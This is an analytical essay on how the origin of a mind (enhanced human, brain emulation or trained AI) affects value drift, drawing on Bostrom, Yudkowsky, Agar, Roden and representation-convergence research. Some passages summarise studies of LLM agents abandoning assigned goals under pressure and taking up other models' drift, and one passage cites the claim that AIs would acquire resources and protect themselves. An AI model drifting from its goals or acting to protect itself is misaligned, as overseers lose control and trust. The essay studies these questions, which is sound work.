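# How the origin of a mind, augmented or artificial, shapes value drift

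## Value drift and the ways a smarter mind could arise

Value drift is a change in a mind's values that the mind did not choose and would not have approved of beforehand. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers discuss it mostly in relation to minds far more capable than any living person, because such a mind could reshape much of the world to suit whatever values it had.

A mind smarter than any unaided human's could arise in more than one way. Doctors might raise a woman's abilities step by step over thirty years, until she solves problems no unaided human could. A laboratory might scan the brain of a man who has just died, run the copy as software and then speed it up. A company might train an AI system on text and rewards, without copying any particular brain. If all three end up equally able, which of them still wants what humans want?

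Test scores measure what an augmented or artificial mind can do, but not what it would do with its abilities. That depends on what the mind cared about when it began, and on what happened to those concerns as its abilities grew.

### What counts as a value, and what counts as drift

Here, a value is something a mind aims at or cares about for its own sake, as its considered choices show. A nurse may work nights to pay for her daughter's schooling, which she wants so that her daughter will have a good life. Of these aims, only her daughter's good life is a value. Slips don't count as considered choices, so a man who shouts at his son when he is tired has not shown that he values shouting. The definition doesn't require consciousness, so it can apply to software too, provided the software's choices are consistent enough to reveal an aim.

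Some definitions of drift are looser. *Value Drift*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, includes any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often one that nobody originally intended. By that definition, a teenager who loses interest in football and discovers poetry has drifted. The narrower definition counts a change as drift only if the earlier mind, told about it, would not endorse it. Someone who pledges at twenty to give money away, grows rich and at sixty finds the pledge silly has drifted if their younger self would have been dismayed. Becoming less selfish is not drift for someone who hoped at twenty to do so. Many cases are less clear, and *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, asks how an AI that learns from people's shifting moral judgements should tell "legitimate" changes from the rest.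 The opposite of drift is value stability, the tendency of values to stay the same while knowledge, ability or circumstances change.

A mind's values can drift without anyone tampering with it. One comment in the LessWrong discussion *Value drift threat models* describes drift as what happens when something other than a mind's own endorsement extends its values to strange situations. A rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough. On that account, the enhanced woman's values could drift even if every operation went perfectly, because her new life puts her in situations she never faced when she formed them.

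### Three time scales

A single mind's values can drift over anything from an afternoon to a lifetime. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a small experiment on drift in AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose one action after another. The researchers told each agent to maximise profit over a simulation of 30 steps and put it under pressure to do otherwise. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted; the others fluctuated only slightly. The researchers then gave the other models the record of one drifting GPT-4o-mini run to continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, took up the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the goal. The experiment shows that a model that is steady on its own can still drift when it continues another model's work. It is weak evidence about values,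 because following an instruction for 30 steps is very different from caring about something for its own sake.

Values can also drift across a lineage, a series of minds in which each one produces or shapes its successor. Examples include parents and children, a copied brain and a modified copy of it, and successive releases of an AI system. A lineage's values can drift even if each individual's values stay the same for life, because each new mind starts with values slightly different from its predecessor's.

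*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a way to put numbers on this for language models. It compares checkpoints, which are saved states of a model at different points in its training. The questions derive from a collection of 8,100 value-laden prompts by people from 75 countries. For each question on a topic *T*, such as immigration, the researchers collect five answers from the model, estimate the probability that each answer takes each of three possible stances, and average the results into a profile *v(T)*. Two measures follow:

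- Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance *s* between an earlier checkpoint *t* and a later one *t′*, or *v(T)ₛ* at *t′* minus *v(T)ₛ* at *t*.
- Drift time is the number of training steps the model takes to reach its peak (or low point) for that stance, divided by all the steps between *t* and *t′*.

In an invented example, the probability that a model favours more immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.55 over the first 200 of 1,000 training steps and goes no higher. The magnitude is 0.25 and the drift time is 0.2, because the full change took a fifth of the training. The method counts every change of stance, welcome or unwelcome, so it is broader than the definition above. It measures what a model writes about a topic rather than what it does. Whether two checkpoints are one mind at two ages or two successive minds is partly a matter of taste.

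Finally, a population's values can shift without any individual changing their mind. Suppose 50 digital minds prize tradition and 50 prize novelty. If each traditionalist makes two copies of itself and the others make none, the traditionalists' share rises from half to three quarters (150 of 200).

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a related result from simulated societies, where language models play personas with values assigned from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. Few personas drifted, but the spread of values across the simulated population was still distorted. With GPT-4o, 1.9% of personas drifted on a strict count and 0.8% on a lenient one. With Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model, the figures were 6.4% and 2.4%.

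### Three routes to a smarter mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape this discussion, was interested in any intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, he saw several plausible routes to such an intellect, including artificial intelligence, the copying of whole brains and the improvement of biological ones. For values, it matters what each route keeps from existing humans and what it has to create from scratch.

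Augmentation raises the abilities of a human being by biological or technical means, before birth or later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from research on AI alignment to the genetic enhancement of intelligence, surveys the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024): gene editing in adult brains, electrodes that link distant brain areas, transplanted neurons, and embryos with chosen genomes. By "strong" enhancement he means, as he explains in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points. An adult who undergoes it brings along a whole existing person, with her memories, attachments and habits, and only the added capacity is new. For adult gene editing, Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread; about two thirds of people lie within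 one SD of the average.)

With embryos, there is no earlier person whose values could be carried over. The child gets human genes, a human brain and presumably a human childhood, and only the combination of genetic variants is new. Benson-Tilsen estimates the possible IQ gain from existing genetic scores, which explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, a little above one third, so raising the score by ten SDs should raise IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points. This estimate assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the observed range, and Benson-Tilsen labels the figures in his own summary table as made up. His definition of intelligence excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a child from an embryo chosen only on its IQ score gets their values in much the same way as other children.

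Emulation produces a software copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Bostrom (2014) describes the process in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them with microscopes. Software then maps the connections, engineers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a very large computer runs the result. The wiring comes from one person, but the neuron models are new, as is whatever fills the gaps where the scan or the science falls short. Those gaps may be large. According to Benson-Tilsen, researchers have some understanding of processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but hardly any of those that take more than five seconds. Bostrom grants that a good enough copy could keep the original's beliefs, desires and personality,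 but he thinks a cruder technique would probably come first and yield a "distorted human-ish mind".

To train an AI, developers set up a large network rather than starting from a person's brain. They adjust the network until its outputs fit a vast body of human writing and other data, then adjust it further with rewards for behaviour they want. The trained AI takes over the record of what millions of humans wrote and did, but the machinery that does its thinking and the process that gives it its aims are new. In a *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to matter, Benson-Tilsen argues that current systems got most of their abilities by copying, in a broad sense, the finished products of human intelligence.

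These routes overlap. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. Such a mind would have a roughly human design but would not inherit anyone's memories.

### Where a mind starts and how far it moves

A mind's starting distance is the gap between its values and human values when it first runs or, for an enhanced adult, when her enhancement begins. Humans disagree about nearly everything, so this gap has to be measured against the range of values found among them. Murderous tyrants fall inside that range, so a mind can start near human values without being good. Later movement is how much the mind's values change after that starting point.

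People often use "drift" both for values that change over time and for values that were wrong from the start. When Benson-Tilsen lists value drift among the dangers of emulation, he means that engineers might make a human-like mind with altered, distorted or alien values. But a copy that has strange values on its first day hasn't drifted, because it started with them. One could reply that the copy is the successor of the dead man it was made from, and that its values have drifted badly from his. Both descriptions are fair, so it helps to specify the point from which drift is measured.

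In the simulated societies, the choice of baseline can hide large errors. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* measures each persona's movement from its first two conversations, so a persona that the model misplays in the same way from the start counts as perfectly stable. Measured drift can therefore be tiny even when the population as a whole looks nothing like the one the researchers specified.

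The four combinations look like this, with an invented case for each:

| | Values move little afterwards | Values move a lot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts near human values** | A woman gains 30 IQ points in middle age and at ninety still cares about the same people and causes. | A faithful copy of a man runs for a thousand subjective years, changing itself as it goes, and ends up indifferent to everything he loved. |
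| **Starts far from human values** | An AI comes out of training caring only about how long a list of prime numbers it can make, and never wavers. | An AI comes out of training with an aim no human shares, and each round of retraining replaces that aim with another equally strange. |

The AI that lists primes never drifts, so anyone who checked only for drift would pass it. Drift can also be good for people. If retraining gave the same AI a concern for people that it would have rejected beforehand, the change would count as drift by the definition above, but everyone else would benefit. Some well-known claims in this field concern only starting distance or only drift. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, which shows humanity as a small dot, is about starting distance.

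### Which comes first

These routes would take different amounts of time. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* concedes that embryo-based enhancement has a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up. He says to "think decades" for adult methods, short of a crash programme, and he expects emulation to take longer than the genetic route. In the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one person guesses that a few hundred million dollars or more could get the genetic techniques working within 5 or 10 years, or 20 to 30 years including the time for the children to grow up. Another guesses about 50 years but admits to not having looked into it much. *New cause area* (2026), an appeal for funding of the same work, gives a figure of 40 or 50 years.

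Estimates for emulation are scarcer and older. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still relies on a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that gave roughly even odds of emulation by 2064. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

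How soon AI will overtake humans across the board is disputed, and Benson-Tilsen rejects the confident view that it will almost certainly happen within 15 years. But under the yearly chances he uses as illustrations, AI would probably overtake humans before strong enhancement arrives. If strong enhancement takes 40 years and AI has a 5% chance of overtaking humans in each year that it hasn't already done so, enhanced humans have about a 13% chance of coming first. At 10% a year, which he considers extremely aggressive, that chance falls to between 1% and 2%.

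The order in which smarter minds arise matters because the first ones much smarter than present humans will probably help to make, guide or block later ones, so their values will affect every other route. AI is advancing now, while most estimates put strong human enhancement decades away, so trained AI will probably have that early influence unless its progress stalls or governments stop it.

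## The space of possible minds

If a trained AI is likely to be the first mind much smarter than people, it matters how unlike people such a mind could be. Discussions of this often borrow a phrase from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds." The space is the set of all ways to build a mind, and human minds take up a small part of it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises Sloman's proposal in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Sloman thought that "behaving systems" plainly include more than one sort of mind. He didn't want to sort the universe into things with minds and things without, and preferred to study how systems resemble and differ from one another. Part of the work would be descriptive, a survey of what different minds can do. The rest would explain those abilities by looking at minds as virtual machines. (A virtual machine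 exists as running software, like a chess program on a laptop, and one can describe how it works without mentioning the chips.)

Sloman also held that the space has many discontinuities. A thermostat has a target temperature but cannot compare that target with others, and there is no obvious way to give it a tenth of that ability. At such a discontinuity, a small change to a design, such as one added part, could greatly change what a mind cares about.

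The biologist Michael Levin also rejects a dividing line between minds and everything else. In his Noema essay *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he traces a person's development from egg cell to adult and finds no point where chemistry turns into mind. That fits less easily with Sloman's discontinuities, but both men could be right, because gradual change can lead to an abrupt one, as when slowly heated water boils.

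In the slides *Can we design a mind*, Sloman (2002) argues that the space of designs has a structure people can understand, and that this structure limited what evolution could produce. Sloman lists the minds of toddlers, bonobos, squirrels, termites and fleas among evolution's products, and disagrees with people who regard such minds as a hopeless tangle of mechanisms that happen to work.

### Yudkowsky's map

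Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of the space in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. It shows minds in general as a sphere, with all humans in a tiny dot inside it. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people as we understand people. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere holds all other minds, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes. Yudkowsky puts natural selection in this larger space, outside the sphere, because it produces intricate designs without having a mind.

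A mind's own characteristics determine whether it belongs in the transhuman ellipse. The posthuman region includes any mind whose design an enhanced person might have ended up with, so an AI with no human ancestor could belong there. Whether present humans could understand a mind in any of these regions is a separate question.

Yudkowsky draws humanity as a dot because humans reproduce sexually. Each child gets a fresh mix of its parents' genes, so a complex organ can persist only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. Suppose a piece of brain machinery needs 20 genes, and 80% of people carry each one, independently of the others. The machinery would work in only about 1% of people, those with all 20. Natural selection can hardly build anything complicated from genes that many people lack, so people share one brain design and differ mostly in the details.

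Nothing ties AI designs together in this way. Yudkowsky writes that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Those two at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. Like a word for "everything that isn't a duck," the word "AIs" covers nearly every possible mind that isn't human, so Yudkowsky considers it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do.

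The argument that human minds occupy only a dot on the map is good, but it concerns how minds are built. A devoted nurse and a nurse who poisons her patients have the same brain design, and a mind built very differently might care about the patients as much as the devoted nurse does. The distance between two minds on the map is therefore a poor measure of how much their values differ. The argument also applies more to some routes to a smarter mind than to others. A child from an embryo chosen among existing gene variants keeps the common design, so she stays in or near the dot. A software copy of a brain starts there too, but engineers could then alter it in ways that no child could inherit.

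### Likeness to humans and consciousness

In a 2016 essay, Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, placed minds along two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. An awake adult is high on both and a stone is low on both. He is most interested in the other combinations, which are harder to imagine, such as "conscious exotica", his name for beings that are conscious but extremely different from any life on Earth.

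Shanahan (2018) doesn't use intelligence as an axis in *The Space of Possible Minds*, and he doubts that a highly intelligent mind must be conscious. He also thinks that aspects of consciousness which occur together in people could occur separately in a machine, so an AI might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer.

Chatbots are hard to place on the axis of human likeness because a single number can't capture both how they behave and how they work. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, calls their behaviour very human-like but what goes on underneath "radically exotic". A child learns language by dealing with other people in a shared world, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At any point in a conversation, the model could continue as any of several characters that fit the text so far, and a user can rewind and get a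 different one.

The other axis, consciousness, also raises problems. Shanahan thinks people will decide whether to call an exotic being conscious by living alongside it. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he denies that consciousness is a hidden fact that we might never be able to discover. Schwitzgebel and Pober are more willing to argue from general principles. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), they argue that it would be suspiciously self-centred to suppose that, of all the universe's diverse beings, only those made of our kind of material are conscious. They see no good evidence that current AI is conscious.

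Neither axis measures values. Shanahan says that current chatbot agents have no needs or desires of their own, not even a desire to help the user. He grants, though, that an agent playing an assistant sends real emails and buys real goods. Values in the sense used here don't require consciousness, so such an agent might still have values.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that people should stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others, partly because the habit leads them to read human traits into AI. That is sound advice for describing minds in general, but checking whether a new mind still wants what humans want requires comparing it with humans.

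### How many minds, and how likely

Yudkowsky supports his map with a count, limited to minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A string of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so there are at least two to the trillionth power of such strings, a number with about 301 billion digits. That is how many chances there are for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do a thing or that none do.

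Yampolskiy argues that the set of possible minds is infinite but countable. If materialism is true, he says, software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. Every mind can then be treated as a program, and every program as a string of binary digits, which represents a whole number. The minds can therefore be listed in order, which makes the set countable. It is infinite because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is *N*, change the favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeat this forever.

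Counting strings exaggerates the variety of minds because it counts minds separately even when most people would say they hardly differ. Yudkowsky's total has the same weakness. Suppose that a human-like mind takes 900 billion bits to specify and the computer ignores any bits that follow. The remaining 100 billion bits can take any values, so the same mind appears 2 to the power of 100 billion times among the trillion-bit strings. A design that is 100 bits shorter appears 2¹⁰⁰ times as often as that. How common a kind of mind seems therefore depends partly on the encoding used to specify minds.

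Many strings don't encode a mind, and finding those that do is hard. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem also rules out a universal test for values, although people may still learn a good deal about the values of one particular program.

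The number of possible designs also can't rule out universal properties, since any property that follows from being a mind at all will appear in every design. Levin claims that all active agents share certain features, among them loops of perception and action, vulnerability to damage, a limited point of view and a desire to understand the world. The loops are nearly part of the definition of "agent", and any finite physical thing can break. The desire to understand is much easier to dispute, because the imaginary AI that wants only a longer list of primes would seek knowledge only when it helped extend the list.

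Even if most possible minds are alien, the next one won't necessarily be likely to be alien. Assuming so would be the more serious mistake. Yudkowsky doesn't make it in the essay, but his picture of a tiny dot in a huge sphere invites it. The probability depends on the process that picks designs. If *p(d)* is the chance that the process produces design *d*, then the chance of an alien mind is the sum of *p(d)* over all the alien designs. That sum is sure to equal the alien share of the space only if every design is equally likely.

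Here is an invented case. Out of a million possible designs, 100 are human-like and the rest are alien.

| How the builders get a mind | Designs they can reach | Human-like designs among them | Chance of a human-like mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw any design at random | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Make small changes to a human brain | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Train a network, with every reachable design equally likely | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
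| Train a network on human data, which makes each human-like design ten times as likely as each alien one | 1,000 | 60 | 39% |

In every row, 99.99% of the space is alien. Both kinds of training reach the same thousand designs, but the chance of a human-like mind rises from 6% to 39% (600 parts in 1,540) when those designs are weighted differently. Nobody knows the real numbers for training. The count refutes both the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI must be friendly and the claim that none could be, but arguing that trained AIs will probably be dangerous, or probably safe, requires evidence about training.

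Yampolskiy classifies minds by the process that produced them. Some are copies of an existing mind, some evolved, and some were designed to have particular properties. Trained AI fits none of these classes neatly, because engineers write the training procedure but not the network it produces. Yampolskiy leaves open whether studying a mind's design or actions could reveal its origin.

### Any goal with any intelligence

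Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yampolskiy contrasts it with the common assumption that highly intelligent minds would all settle on the same goal.

"Intelligence" here means, roughly, skill at predicting events and finding ways to bring about a chosen result. Knowing how to get a result doesn't make a mind want it, so a planner able to stop an epidemic could use the same skill to start one. The word "almost" is needed because a few combinations of intelligence and goals don't work. A very simple mind can't hold a goal that takes a million bits to state, and a highly intelligent mind whose only goal was to be unintelligent would soon lose its intelligence.

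Some moral philosophers would object that a person who fully understands why cruelty is wrong can't remain indifferent to it. If they are right, a mind with perfect understanding couldn't be cruel. A defender of the thesis can answer that this moral understanding goes beyond skill at prediction and planning, and that a mind with only that skill would be just as powerful. This answer meets the objection, but it doesn't settle whether the minds people actually build would also have moral understanding.

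The thesis implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee good values, but it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Height and weight can combine in many ways, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Similarly, a training method that makes an AI more capable might also push its goals in a consistent direction, good or bad, and the thesis would still be true.

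Different goals can also lead to similar behaviour. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, expected intelligent machines to acquire resources and protect themselves. He based this on ordinary economic reasoning rather than on any particular goal, so two AIs that both stockpile computers may have entirely different goals.

### Does training narrow the space?

Researchers have studied how far training shapes a network by comparing the representations formed by separately trained networks. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network turns an input into, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common model of the world, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the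 Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

If the hypothesis held in full, minds with very different starting points would come to represent the world in much the same way. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) takes roughly this view, and describes architecture, training and type of input as having little apparent influence on networks' eventual representations.

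Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to the picture in a vision network's representation and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model's. The pair's score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, and the final score is the average over all pairs. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models scored higher, which the researchers took as a sign of convergence.

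Later tests have weakened the case. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far larger collections of pictures. One pair of networks scored 0.135 on the original 1,024 items but only 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Scores for pairs of networks that learned from the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as their collections grew, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

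The vision network and the language model agree less in larger collections because each has more close matches to choose from. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car, and both networks will find it. In a collection of millions, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of all items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, agreement stayed steady. The networks agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

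Koepke and colleagues also checked whether better language models still resemble vision networks more closely. Across 55 models, the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, it levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the average of those scores did.

The measurements had another flaw. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best match, the one researchers usually report. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to pair each picture with a random caption, recorded the resulting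 scores, and counted only similarity above those scores.

After that correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is fine-grained. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so they think this is still the same broad agreement about categories.

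The dispute is now partly about what should count as similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the rival measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained models reliably share. If that is right, the way people make a network still matters after it becomes capable.

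Networks could resemble one another without resembling us. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) predicts that more capable models should also become more like the human brain in how they represent things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests a way to test this: if brains share the ideal representation, whatever makes models more alike, such as greater size, should also make them more like brains.

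These networks' agreement about broad categories may come from the human data rather than from the structure of the world, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions the networks learn from. An AI that learned from something else might not share those categories. Koepke and colleagues also cite work showing that networks can behave alike even when they differ internally, so human-like answers are weak evidence of a human-like mind.

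Training probably narrows the ways AIs categorize the world, at least roughly, but AIs that share categories can still have different aims. Two AIs might pick out the same photographs of people in pain, and one might want to help those people while the other didn't care. To tell these AIs apart, researchers have to study the choices each one makes.

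## Which new minds humans could recognise

Researchers can learn an AI's aims from its choices only if they can make sense of those choices. The same goes for an enhanced person or a software copy of a brain. People often say that a much smarter mind would or would not be "recognisable", and they may mean any of three things:

- We could read its behaviour as reasoned, and say what it was trying to do and why.
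- We would share enough of its concerns to judge whether its life was going well or badly.
- We would see it as a continuation of ourselves, as a woman sees her own old age or her grandchildren.

Humans could recognise a new mind in one way but not in another. An imaginary AI that wants only a longer list of primes is easy to understand, since it buys computers to find primes, but nobody shares its one concern or would call it family. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines Joe Bloggs, who judges by his own standards that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. Bloggs still might not gain by becoming Haydn, because the change would wipe out his memories, goals and whole personality. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar describes nearly the reverse case, using the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens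 take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but now have the aliens' values. A man changed in this way might remember his wedding perfectly but not care what happened to his wife.

### The case that enhanced people stay recognisable

Yudkowsky's map places transhuman minds, however smart, among people as we understand them. It does so by definition, so it can't show that any particular enhanced person belongs there. The brain design that humans share is a better reason to expect that an enhanced person would. In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky warns that predicting what a mind in general will do by imagining yourself in its place usually gives a wrong, human-like answer. The method works tolerably well between humans because of their shared brain design, most of which an enhanced adult keeps.

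Bostrom imagines a person gradually becoming posthuman, which he defines as having at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He considers the capacities to stay healthy, to think, and to respond with feeling to life and other people. At first she concentrates better and remembers names. She takes up the saxophone, still enjoys gossip magazines and helps to found a local group that campaigns for political prisoners. At 170 she plays games that combine dance, humour and faculties no human has. Her language has grown out of English and can express thoughts that unenhanced people couldn't have. She also helps people in trouble and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine such a life "trails off" if we try to look further ahead.

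By age 170, the posthuman in Bostrom's story is hard to understand, and we would miss much of what she says, but we can still easily share her concerns. But Bostrom wrote those concerns into the story. His thesis doesn't require more than that, because he claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, not all or most.

He also thinks she could remain the same person. He thinks the case for this is strongest if she gains capacities without losing old ones, changes gradually and freely chooses each step. It also helps if she can still sometimes use her old capacities, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and can fit the change into her life story. An enhanced adult could meet all these conditions. They don't apply to a child from a selected embryo, who has no earlier self to continue, so the parents' sense that the child continues them has to rest on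 descent and upbringing.

Bostrom answers those who find the conditions too lax by pointing out that growing up is also a radical change. An adult thinks far better than an infant and has lost the infant's ability to learn a language without an accent. He argues that if a standard of identity is so strict that no one could survive becoming posthuman, then no child survives becoming an adult either, and we don't consider growing up a misfortune. The comparison holds for identity. But a child grows into a kind of being that already exists and is there to raise her, so her parents know roughly what she will come to care about, while nobody has that basis for predicting what the first posthuman will care about.

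### The case that radical enhancement breaks the tie

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that the value of experiences is relative to a species, which gives humans a strong reason to remain human. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) supplies one of the premises missing from his short statement of the argument, that humans should pursue what promotes or honours their own values. If those values depend on human ways of living, a posthuman life could be excellent for a posthuman and humans could still have no reason to want it.

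Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of *Humanity's End* takes Agar's major objection to be that we have no evidence posthumans would share any of our values, relationships or culture. Agar asks what basis Bostrom has for expecting them to go on enjoying quantum physics and chess. Bronstein agrees with Agar, noting that we are close relatives of chimpanzees, yet few people take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. The comparison fits many generations of altered embryos better than an enhanced adult, who would remember enjoying chess.

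Agar argues that defenders of radical enhancement must show that the outcomes they hope for are very probable, not just possible. Bostrom's story can't show that, and he didn't write it to. Humans can easily follow the reasoning in one of Agar's darker scenarios too, but that doesn't make it reassuring. People who expect to live for many centuries have more years to lose, so they would have good reason to test medical treatments on people who don't.

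Agar doesn't object to moderate enhancement, which stays within the abilities of the best unenhanced humans. A gain of 50 IQ points would take an average person to 150, which some living people reach. Much of what Benson-Tilsen calls strong enhancement would therefore be moderate by Agar's definition, unless the person began near the top of the human range.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to keep the future human for a different reason. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that our moral judgements stop working as future civilisations become less like present humans. We know what is wrong with murdering a person, but Hoel thinks we can say nothing interesting about murdering one member of a planet-wide mind, or a digital being with endless copies. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether anything in Shakespeare's work still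 reflects life in the future civilisation, and whether its members can still appreciate the plays. People who settle the galaxy or live for centuries could pass, and Hoel notes that many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal.

Hoel repeatedly calls inhuman futures horrors, but we can't know that they are if we can't judge them. He can answer that humanness is valuable in itself, so we can mourn its loss without judging what replaces it. Some people reject that premise. One reader replied under the essay that humanness is the first thing we should get rid of, because it makes today's small inconvenience feel more real than tomorrow's catastrophe. Whether an unrecognisable future would be worse is a separate question. Bostrom expects posthumans to pass at least the second half of the test. He writes that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight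 in simple folk songs.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden thinks nobody can settle this quarrel in advance. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he begins by distinguishing two senses of "human". In the narrow sense, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. In the wide sense, anything is human if it both depends on the network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines to keep working and contributes to that network. Farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes are all human in the wide sense. Roden's reason for including tools is that much of what we think of as human ability belongs to people and their tools together. For example, people can't multiply large numbers using only an inborn number sense, so they rely on methods and notation that their culture has stored.

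A wide human descendant is anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of this network or by an earlier wide human descendant. The definition covers a child with edited genes, a software copy of a brain, a trained AI and whatever they go on to produce, but it doesn't settle whether any of them is human.

A descendant becomes disconnected when technical change has enabled it to leave the network, sustain itself and reproduce on its own. Roden calls such a being, and its own wide descendants, posthuman. He defines the word by independence, whereas Bostrom defines it by capacity. An enhanced woman with an IQ of 250 who still needed shops and hospitals would not be posthuman in Roden's sense. A colony of copied brains that ran its own mines and power stations would be, even if it still read Shakespeare. Roden excluded the AI of his day because people had to build,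 maintain and power it, and today's chatbots still rely on people in the same way.

This definition doesn't require a list of traits that every human must have. Roden treats humanity as one large historical individual, much as some biologists treat a species, and parts of it can split off. Agar also borrows from biology and places the break where enhanced and unenhanced people no longer have children together. Roden objects that reproductive barriers matter less once laboratories can move genes between species, and that the test doesn't apply to minds that don't reproduce sexually.

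In one of his examples, descendants share thoughts directly, in a rich format without sentences. They might lose language altogether, and with it the kind of belief that a sentence can state, such as that Lima is in Peru. A grandmother might see one of them as her grandson but be unable to follow his reasons. They could diverge from us slowly or only partly, and some might still be able to talk to us a little.

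Roden thinks we can't judge posthumans in advance because "disconnected" describes only a being's relation to the human network. Many unrelated technologies might lead to disconnection, and the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working prototype. He also finds it plausible that a disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. He compares our position to that of nineteenth-century forecasters, who couldn't have predicted that modern programming languages would build on the formal logic of Boole and Frege. Once one disconnection had occurred, people could start to predict others of the same type.

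He concludes from this that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because we ought to assess where our technology may lead and we can assess posthumans only once some exist. He considers the objection that we should avoid this out of caution. He answers that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-range effects would forbid almost all technology, and that a milder rule would require evidence of harm that we won't have until a disconnection is near.

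I am wary of that step on Roden's behalf, because people can know the one thing that matters about a being without knowing most other things about it.

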